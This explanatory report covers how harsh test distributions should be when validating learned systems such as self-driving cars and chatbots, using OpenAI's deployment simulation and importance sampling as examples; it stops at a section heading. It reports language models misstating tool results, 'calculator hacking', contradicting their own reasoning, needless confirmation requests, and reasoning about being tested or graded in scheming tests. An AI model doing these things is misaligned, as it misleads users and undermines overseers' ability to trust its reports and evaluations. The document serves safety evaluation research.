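# Choosing how pessimistic test distributions should be when validating learned systems

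## What a test distribution is and why its severity must be chosen

A learned system is a machine or program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Examples include self-driving cars, many robots and language models such as ChatGPT. Nobody can tell from inspecting a trained network how it will behave in every situation, so developers test it before release. They put it in various situations, count the failures and use the count to decide whether it is safe enough. The count depends as much on the situations as on the system. A car that handles ten thousand quiet suburban drives may still do badly when a child runs into the road.

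Anyone who tests a learned system has to decide how hard the tests should be. Testers can sample situations as often as they expect them in use, sample difficult ones more often, or search for the worst ones they can find. A dangerous system may pass if the tests are too mild, and a sound one may fail if they are too harsh. The choice of severity can also change which of two systems scores better.

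### The basic terms

Engineers who work on vehicles and aircraft have the most settled vocabulary for this. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a test as a system operating in an environment where disturbances can make it fail. A companion post from the Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, the weather and the behaviour of other road users as examples of disturbances. A *situation*, written x, is one complete setting of these disturbances. For a car, x covers everything that the traffic, the weather and the sensors do over a stretch of driving. For a chatbot, x is the conversation up to the model's reply.

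A *failure* is a violation of a safety property that the tester sets in advance. For two aircraft, the property might be that they never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. For a chatbot, it is usually a written policy, and a human or another model judges whether a reply broke it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a judge strict enough to flag borderline replies will report a higher failure rate for the same model.

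The *nominal distribution*, written p, is the probability distribution of the situations that the system's makers expect it to meet in use. They can build it from recorded data or from expert judgement. The *failure probability* is the chance that the system fails in a situation drawn from p:

P(fail) = Σ p(x) · F(x), summed over all situations x,

where F(x) is the chance of failure in situation x. In the setting of Corso and colleagues, F(x) is always 0 or 1, because the same disturbances always lead to the same outcome. A language model can answer one prompt in many ways, so F(x) can lie anywhere in between. Kaur mentions a prompt from the model card of Anthropic's Claude 2 on which about half of the sampled responses went wrong.

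The *test distribution*, written q, is the distribution from which the tester draws. When q equals p, the share of failed tests estimates the failure probability directly. When q differs from p, it estimates the failure probability under q, which can be very far from the one under p. Kaur's argument supposes that a system fails only in a set of situations that makes up almost none of q and almost all of p. The system will pass almost every test and then fail nearly every time in use. So without some assumption that links q to p, a clean result on q puts no upper limit on the failure probability under p.

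Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from real users. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This finding covers only ordinary traffic. The benchmarks may resemble what real attackers type much more closely, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check against.

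### Severity, plausibility and realism

*Severity* is how heavily a test distribution weights situations in which the system is likely to fail. *Plausibility* is how likely a situation, or a whole shifted distribution, is to occur in use. *Realism* is how closely a test reproduces what the system would meet in use, whether the situation is common or rare. A tester can change each of these separately, though they are easily confused as "how extreme" a test is.

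When a simulated test has another driver cut in front of a self-driving car on a motorway, a smaller gap makes the test more severe. Its plausibility depends on how often drivers really cut in that closely. Its realism depends on whether the simulated car brakes as hard as the real one and whether the rendered images resemble what the real car's cameras would record. A cut-in with two metres to spare may be very rare and still be simulated faithfully. If the simulator makes the car's brakes too weak, even a routine cut-in is unrealistic. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that unrealistic acceleration rates can lead testers to wrong conclusions about an autopilot.

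A test can be too severe or too mild to be useful. If the gap is so short that no car with those brakes could avoid a crash, the crash is no evidence against the autopilot. Li and colleagues argue that most methods for generating critical scenarios ignore what the vehicle can physically do and so reject autopilots unfairly. As a mild case, they describe a car approaching a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive through without changing anything. A reckless autopilot would also pass this test. Failing a system that is safe in use is a *false alarm*, and passing one that is unsafe in use is *false assurance*.

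OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures help testers judge how often a chatbot might plausibly face such conversations. They also show that p needs a unit, because counting users and counting messages give different rates for the same problem.

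Because such conversations are so rare, OpenAI tests on ordinary traffic and also on a deliberately more severe set of conversations, chosen as highly likely to draw a bad response. On more than 1,000 of these about self-harm and suicide, automated graders scored a new version of GPT-5 as 91% compliant with the desired behaviour, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI warns that the remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often the model goes wrong in actual use.

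Realism is a separate matter, and test conversations often don't read like ones a person would actually have. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a model label transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional evaluation, but only about 5% of real conversations.

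Severity also depends on the system being tested. The driving benchmark Test14-Hard consists of scenes chosen because PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner (the software that chooses the car's path), failed on them. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. The rule-based planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026) can, and it scored 5.34 points higher on those scenes. Its advantage came from lane changes and replanning, not sophisticated reasoning, so many of the scenes were hard for PDM-Closed in particular.

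Something similar happens with chatbots. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that two older models refuse fewer harmful requests than the new one on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. OpenAI says this is expected because the prompts came from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. A test built from one system's failures puts that system at a disadvantage in any comparison.

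### Three testing tasks

How much p matters depends on what the tester wants to find out. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks.

In *falsification*, the tester looks for any situation x in which the system violates the safety property, regardless of p(x). One counterexample is enough. In *most-likely failure analysis*, the tester looks for the failure x with the largest p(x). For the motorway car, falsification might find a crash that requires a cut-in, a burst of sensor noise and a sudden downpour within the same second, while most-likely failure analysis would find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a crash. In *failure probability estimation*, the tester estimates the sum P(fail), so every failure counts in proportion to how often it occurs.

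Finding a system's most likely failure is a poor substitute for estimating its overall probability of failure. Suppose one system fails in a single situation that makes up one in a million of its uses, and another fails in a thousand situations that each make up one in ten million. The second system's most likely failure is ten times rarer than the first's, but its overall probability of failure is a hundred times higher.

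The survey treats the system as a *black box*, whose insides the tester either does not know or cannot usefully reason about. Formal verification, the alternative, can prove that no failure exists, but it needs a mathematical model of the system and does not scale to large neural networks. Black-box testers can declare a system safe if an adequate search finds no failure, or if the estimated failure probability is below some threshold. The post from the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure.

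### Two systems and two rankings

The severity of a test distribution can change which of two systems fails less often. In an invented example, hard situations make up 0.1% of expected use, which is about the order of magnitude of OpenAI's figures for conversations about suicide. System A fails in 1 in 10 million ordinary situations and 1 in 1,000 hard ones. System B fails in 1 in 500,000 ordinary situations and 1 in 10,000 hard ones. A therefore fails one-twentieth as often as B in ordinary situations but ten times as often in hard ones.

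In expected use, the failure probabilities are

A: 0.999 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1.1 per million,

B: 0.999 × 1/500,000 + 0.001 × 1/10,000 ≈ 2.1 per million.

A is nearly twice as safe. On a test made up only of hard situations, A fails 1,000 times per million and B 100 times, so A looks ten times worse. Other mixtures fall in between:

| Share of hard situations in the test | Failures of A per million | Failures of B per million |
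|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% (expected use) | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.21% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 100.1 | 11.8 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 |

Only the mixture of situations changes from row to row, so the test's severity determines which system looks safer. B looks safer once hard situations make up more than about 0.21% of the test, roughly twice their share in expected use. That margin is uncomfortably small. If the makers have underestimated the share of hard situations by a little more than a factor of two, B is also safer in actual use, and the test on expected conditions gave the wrong ranking.

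Testing on expected conditions is also slow. A million draws from p would give about one failure of A and two of B, far too few to tell the systems apart. Ten thousand hard situations would give about ten failures of A and one of B. That difference is much easier to see, but it shows how the systems compare in hard situations rather than in expected conditions.

B is plausible, at least for driving software, because a system that handles hard situations better does not necessarily handle easy ones better. Li and colleagues call an autopilot "rational" if passing a critical test implies passing less critical ones, and "determinate" if passing a manoeuvre from one state implies passing it from every state along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested did not satisfy these properties. Conversely, *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) cautions that better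 results in average driving do not necessarily reduce the rare failures that matter most for safety.

*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case similar to that of A and B. The paper tests a rule that shortens a driving planner's path when a vision-language model's output indicates that the car must stop ahead. On navtest, a benchmark of recorded real scenes, the rule raised the score by 3.7 points on the 344 hard scenes, where the underlying planner failed a basic safety check, and lowered it by 2.1 points on the others. Only about 3% of navtest scenes are hard, so the overall score fell by about 2 points. On navhard, where about 29% of the simulated frames are hard, the overall score rose by 0.3 points, which is within noise. Based on the navtest figures, the gains and losses would cancel out on a test with about 36% hard scenes. The similarity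 to A and B is loose, because the score also rewards progress and comfort, and Jain and colleagues describe their split into hard and other scenes as exploratory. Still, a developer who had only navtest could easily reach a different decision from one who had only navhard.

The clearest evidence for language models comes from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who tried to predict whether a given kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common when a new model replaced an old one. One method took a uniform sample of real conversations and had the new model write the next reply. The other used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. When the true rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the uniform sample predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while the Challenging Prompts did so 54% of the time,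 barely better than chance. The gap is wide, but the exact percentages are uncertain because the comparison covers only a few categories of content over a few releases.

A severe test and ordinary use can also give conflicting results for a single update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new model did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm conversations with simulated, adversarial users, but online experiments with real users showed no increase in bad responses. The model may be worse in situations too rare for the experiments to detect, as A is, or the simulated users may behave unlike real ones. The first explanation concerns the test's severity and the second its realism, and they call for different responses. OpenAI said that it would investigate.

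Expected use is still not the right test for every purpose. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

### Four ways of setting severity

Testers can sample situations from expected use, so that q equals p, and with a large enough sample A will do better than B. They can sample from harder conditions and weight the results to undo the shift, which can recover the same rates of 1.1 and 2.1 per million from far fewer tests. They can search for failures regardless of how often they occur, and a good enough search will find some in both systems. Or they can take the worst case over an ambiguity set, which is a bounded set of distributions around p. Which system does better then depends on whether the set includes distributions with a hard share of 0.21%.

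## Sampling from the conditions expected in use

The simplest choice is to sample test conditions from the nominal distribution and estimate the failure probability as k/n, where k is the number of failures in n runs. Statisticians call this *Monte Carlo* testing. It works the same way regardless of the system's internals or the complexity of the situations, and its estimate is correct on average.

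A single estimate can still be far off. When failures are rare, the count k typically differs from its expected value by about the square root of that value. The relative error of the estimate is therefore about 1/√(nP), where P is the true failure probability and nP is the expected number of failures. To estimate P to within 20% with 95% confidence, the tester needs about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures. System A, which fails 1.1 times per million runs in expected use, would need about 87 million runs to produce that many, and System B, at 2.1 per million, would need about 46 million.

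Ranking A and B takes fewer runs than measuring either failure rate accurately. A tester who already knew B's rate could run A ten million times and expect about 11 failures. Nearly four in five such tests would show, with 95% confidence, that A's rate is lower than B's.

### What a test without failures shows

Many tests of good systems end with no failures at all, and a count of zero still puts a limit on P. If the runs are independent, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − P)ⁿ. By convention, testers look for the value of P at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

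(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − P) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small P, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so

P ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n runs without a failure, its failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is the *zero-failure bound*. The confidence describes the procedure, in that a system with a failure probability above 3/n has less than a 5% chance of completing n runs without a failure.

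Suppose the tester runs System A 100,000 times in expected conditions. The chance of seeing no failure is e^(−0.11), or about 90%. If none occurs, the bound is 30 per million, about 27 times A's true rate. System B has an 81% chance of running the same test without a failure, which would give it the same bound. In almost three-quarters of such trials, neither system fails and the tester has no basis for ranking them.

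With a stricter requirement, the test can reject a good system. If the developer demands 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2 per million, the system must complete 1.5 million runs without a failure. B, which is slightly worse than the requirement, would pass about 4% of the time. A easily meets the requirement but would still pass only 19% of the time. The tester can allow a few failures, but then needs more runs to reach the same confidence.

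The bound also holds only if the runs are independent. A thousand conversations with the same ten users, or a thousand drives along the same road, provide less evidence than a thousand independent runs would.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants ran into this limit decades ago. US aviation guidance set a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours in civil airliners, although the figure excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is not extravagant. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an airliner has many critical systems.

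They ask what an observer should believe after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. Their method is Bayesian: the observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the rate, the result is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should expect an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the system must already have run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 114 years.

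An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can reach a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion depends mostly on the earlier trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours after testing for a thousand hours must essentially believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

They looked for other evidence that could justify such a belief and found little that was strong enough. One candidate is a good record with a development method. If all n products built with the method so far have succeeded, and the observer started out ignorant of its success rate, the expected chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in a row, that chance is 90%, far below what an airliner needs.

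Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. Total testing time rose from 22 to 70 times the estimated mean at that point. Each fix may also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can give confidence that it hasn't. Similarly, a developer who retrains a learned system after a failed test has a new model to test.

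Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the obstacle is a shortage of evidence, which better statistics cannot fix. One response is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely so heavily on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

Mechanical engineers can also test a product under more stress than it will meet in use. A bridge that holds twice its expected load will almost certainly hold the expected one. This inference requires that the stress factor can be identified and that the system responds to it smoothly, and software usually meets neither condition. In 1993 nobody knew how to describe the "stress" of a program's environment well enough to convert results from one environment to another. Reweighted sampling avoids part of this difficulty by using the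 probabilities of the situations instead of a measure of stress.

### How many miles a self-driving car would need

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) apply the same arithmetic to test drives on public roads. Their benchmark is the record of American drivers in 2013, and they assume for simplicity that this record is known exactly.

| What the test drive must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
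|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate below the human one, if the car is 20% better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

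The figure of 275 million miles is the zero-failure bound, 3 divided by the rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. If the car were only 5% safer than human drivers, the requirement would grow to 215 billion miles. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously by 2015 and had been in 11 crashes.

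The table also shows that the answer depends heavily on which failure the tester counts. Crashes are nearly 200 times more common than deaths, and a large fleet can drive enough miles to compare crash rates, as indicated by the title of *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. But a car that crashes less often could in principle have crashes that are more often fatal, so a low crash rate does not establish a low death rate.

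In the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list on system safety objects that the mileage figures treat the car as a complete unknown. Nobody would put a car on the road without extensive precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that developers already had. The criticism is fair, but it returns us to the difficulty of justifying strong prior beliefs. The contributor also notes that such calculations assume that nothing changes, so that every mile already driven counts as evidence about the next one. Since a real car's software and surroundings do change, claims that fail even under this generous assumption are badly overoptimistic.

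### Where the nominal distribution comes from

These calculations take p as given. In practice, testers have to estimate it from records in one of two ways. They can replay logged drives or conversations, picked at random with equal probability. Every test situation has then really occurred, but the test can't contain anything missing from the logs. Alternatively, they can describe each situation by a few quantities, such as the speed of a car and the gap left by a driver who cuts in, fit a probability distribution to the logged values, and draw new situations from it. This produces combinations that nobody has recorded, but their estimated probabilities depend on the shape of the fitted distribution, which the data constrain least in the rare cases that matter most.

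The records have gaps. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that counting unreported crashes raises the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. IIHS warns that neither California's crash database nor the national one for self-driving vehicles makes it easy to compare crash rates, because regulators set up the national one mainly to track defects and enforce recalls. Chat logs leave out conversations that a company isn't allowed to read or can't process.

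In the running example, the important quantity in p is the share of hard situations. Estimating this share takes far less data than estimating a failure probability, because the tester only has to recognise a hard situation, not wait for the system to fail in one. If 0.1% of use is hard, 100,000 records will contain about 100 hard situations, and the tester can place the share between roughly 0.08% and 0.12%. This range is well below 0.21%, the share above which B becomes the better system.

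This precision applies only to the period in which the records were made, because p changes over time. The American traffic death rate, a benchmark for self-driving cars, fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Williams and colleagues write that what people type to chatbots changes with new applications and tools, world events, changes in privacy rules and the seasons. Releasing a more capable model can also change what people ask for. If hard situations went from 0.1% to 0.25% of use after a release, the ranking of A and B would reverse, and the tester could not have predicted this from older records, however many there were.

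Williams and colleagues also measured how much misbehaviour rates vary from week to week while the same model is in service. For the median category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Some of it may be due to OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions during that time, rather than to changes in usage. The variation still makes it harder to choose which period to sample records from. A long window covers more kinds of use and averages out seasonal changes, while a short recent one is closer to the conditions in which the next model will be used. The researchers used a long window and later concluded that a recent one might have been better.

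### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *deployment simulation*, which Williams and colleagues published in June 2026, is Monte Carlo testing for language models. The researchers take a uniform sample of user messages from recent traffic and keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message (the *prefix*). They replace the old model's reply with one from the new model and grade it. The share of bad replies is their forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

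In the notation used so far, x is a prefix and the forecast is

Σ p_old(x) · F_new(x),

while the rate that users will actually experience is Σ p_new(x) · F_new(x). The forecast can therefore go wrong if the new model's users bring different conversations, or if the new model behaves differently in the simulation than it would in service.

Before release, an automated audit also searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers then finalise the instructions for the graders, which are language models. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts. They simulate only one reply per conversation, because simulating several did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

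The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate, harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concern misleading or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and it excludes temporary chats, business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files. Its p therefore represents only a filtered slice of ChatGPT use.

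### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was better than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts at predicting the direction of large changes, but this comparison is based on only 13 cases. Each case is one category of content at one switch from one model to another. The simulation was right in 12 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

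The gap looks smaller in the detailed results of Williams and colleagues. Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 of 10 and the Challenging Prompts 7 of 10. The ties on extremism are a real weakness of the test, since it could not register changes that did happen in use. But they show that the prompts no longer elicited unsafe answers from these models on that subject, not that the test predicted changes in the wrong direction.

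The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this high correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, a pattern that last year's figures would also reproduce.

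For this reason the researchers compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a very simple rival, which assumes that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. They had registered this comparison in advance. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories and no better overall. Some of the individual results, in cases per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
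|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning contradicts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count, which gives common misbehaviours a lot of weight. The simulation would have beaten its simple rival overall if it had not scored so poorly on the categories in the last two rows of the table.

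The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This fits the purpose of the method, since developers most need to know about large changes. But developers don't know before release which rates will change, so they can't trust the simulation only in those cases.

The comparison with the Challenging Prompts also calls for caution. The simulation predicted actual rates better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected an error that had made the Challenging Prompts look worse than they were, and they say the corrected test should not count as confirmatory. They had also improved the simulation and revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

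### A forecast 21 times too low

The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who trusted the simulation would have been falsely reassured, because it predicted a steep fall from the previous model's rate when the rate in fact tripled.

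To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations after release, so a change in what users were asking could not explain any remaining error. Most of the error remained and so came from the simulated environment. They suspect the software that ran the model, which differed from the software OpenAI uses to serve real users, and say they have since fixed this. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5.

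Even a test distribution with the right conversations in the right proportions can give a badly wrong failure rate if the test environment is unrealistic. This source of error is encouraging for the method because OpenAI can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask next year.

Calculator hacking also provides the only evidence on whether the audit can detect new problems. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit detected it when the researchers later simulated that model's release. This is only one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues take this to exclude any new kind more common than about 0.003%, assuming that the audit always detects a behaviour that occurs ten times or more and that there are at most ten new kinds. That limit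 is nearly seven times the zero-failure bound for a sample of that size, which would be about 0.0004%, mostly because an auditor is unlikely to recognise a new pattern from a single example.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Drawing prefixes from real traffic removes most of the clues that reveal a test. To check this, Williams and colleagues compared real conversations with GPT-5.2, simulated ones and several conventional tests on three measures. A separate copy of the model labelled the transcripts as tests or real use. A monitor read the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Another monitor looked for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

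| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Tests of capability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

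On all three measures, the simulation is close to real use and far from the alignment tests. The labels probably overstate how subtle the model's judgement is, since the clues in its reasoning were mainly obvious ones, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Some real conversations also look like tests because they contain such clues, as when users bring homework or try out what the model can do.

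The 26.80% figure comes almost entirely from one large set of scenarios about sabotaging safety research. In eight of the 15 sets of scheming tests, the model's reasoning contained no mention of an alignment test, although the labelling copy recognised nearly all the transcripts as tests. The absence of such mentions is therefore weak evidence that a test looks real.

### Simulating the tools that a model uses

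Replaying a conversation is straightforward when the model only writes text. An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks with tools, may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task. The files will have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues solve this by having another language model simulate the tools. They tried it on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's agent Codex. The simulating model was given what the tools had returned in the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

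The researchers measured realism by showing a judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asking which was real. The *realism win rate*, the share of cases in which the judge picked the simulated one, was 11.6% without these aids and 49.5% with all of them. If the judge could not tell the two apart, the rate would be 50%. The judge was built on GPT-5.4, and the researchers had refined the simulator against it over eight rounds while also trying to strengthen the judge. A better judge might still detect differences, which other measures of realism can help test.

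A more direct check was to simulate GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, where the true rates of misbehaviour were known, and the simulated rates roughly matched them. The method may do less well with a new model that approaches a task very differently, because the record of the original task is then less useful for predicting what the tools would have returned.

OpenAI has since simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks to assess GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

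### A public substitute for private records

Only the developer has the private conversations that this method needs. Outside researchers can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On average, the resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

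Outsiders also lack access to the models' full reasoning, which the graders use to detect some kinds of deception. Withholding this reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

The companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covers more models and shows where the substitute fails. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains little use of models as agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Old, simple records can be good enough for ordinary conversation but nearly useless for a kind of use that developed after they were collected.

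Sheahan and Carroll also report a case in which mild and severe tests ranked models similarly. They replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For 11 of these models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating long, artificial conversations that try to provoke serious misconduct. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

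This agreement seems to count against the worry that severity determines which system looks safer. A model that behaves well in everyday use may also tend to behave well under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll's more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, rather than rare, serious ones. They do not know which explanation is right. Either way, the agreement concerns overall scores, and two models with similar scores could still differ as A and B do.

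### What a sample of ordinary use misses

OpenAI estimates that deployment simulation in its current form cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, or 5 times per million. A and B fail at rates of 1.1 and 2.1 per million, so the method could not tell them apart or reliably detect that they fail.

A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below that level, a developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, users would encounter it about ten times daily. A larger simulation would also produce more false flags to review. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 100,000, someone would have to sort through about 100 false flags for every real failure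 of this kind.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the bias, which would lower this limit. Another option is to extrapolate from the failures in a small sample to a larger deployment.

Neither would help with situations missing from the records altogether. If a new model can do something that no earlier model could, such as operate a new tool, old conversations will contain few requests for it. The logs also show only how people tried to misuse the old model, and after a release those people will look for whatever works on the new one. OpenAI presents deployment simulation as a complement to red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail, and to targeted tests for rare but severe risks.

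## Testing in harder conditions and correcting the result

For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggested *importance sampling*, which statisticians have long used to estimate the probability of rare events. The tester draws situations from a *proposal distribution* q that is more severe than expected use, then weights each failure to correct for the extra severity. If a situation comes up ten times as often in the test as in use, a failure in it counts as a tenth of a failure.

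### How the weights work

Suppose the tester draws n situations x₁, ..., xₙ from q, and Cᵢ is 1 if the system fails in situation xᵢ and 0 if it does not. The estimate of the failure probability is

P̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · Cᵢ, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The ratio w(x) is the *importance weight*. A single run draws situation x with probability q(x), fails in it with probability F(x), and then adds w(x) to the sum. On average it therefore adds

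Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · F(x) = Σ p(x) · F(x) = P(fail).

Because q cancels, the estimate is correct on average for any proposal that gives some probability to every situation in which the system can fail in use. Statisticians call such an estimate *unbiased*. The term describes the average over many repetitions of the whole test, and a single repetition can still be far off. How far depends on the variance:

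Var(P̂) = (1/n) · [Σ p(x)² · F(x)/q(x) − P²].

Since q(x) is in the denominator, the variance is large if the system fails in situations that are fairly common in use but rare in the test. Most tests will then contain no such failure, and their estimates will be too low. Occasionally a test will contain one, and its large weight will make the estimate far too high.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that the proposal with the lowest variance draws each situation in proportion to p(x) · √F(x). If the same situation always has the same outcome, F(x) is 0 or 1 and the square root makes no difference. The ideal proposal then draws only failures, in the proportions in which they occur in use, and every weight equals P, their total probability. One test would give the exact answer, but the tester would already have to know P and all the failures.

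If the outcome is partly random, as with a language model, the tester should oversample each situation in proportion to the square root of its failure rate. When one situation leads to failure 100 times as often as another, the tester should oversample it only ten times as much. Situations that rarely lead to failure still need many tests, because together they may account for much of P.

### An estimate that is 20 times too low

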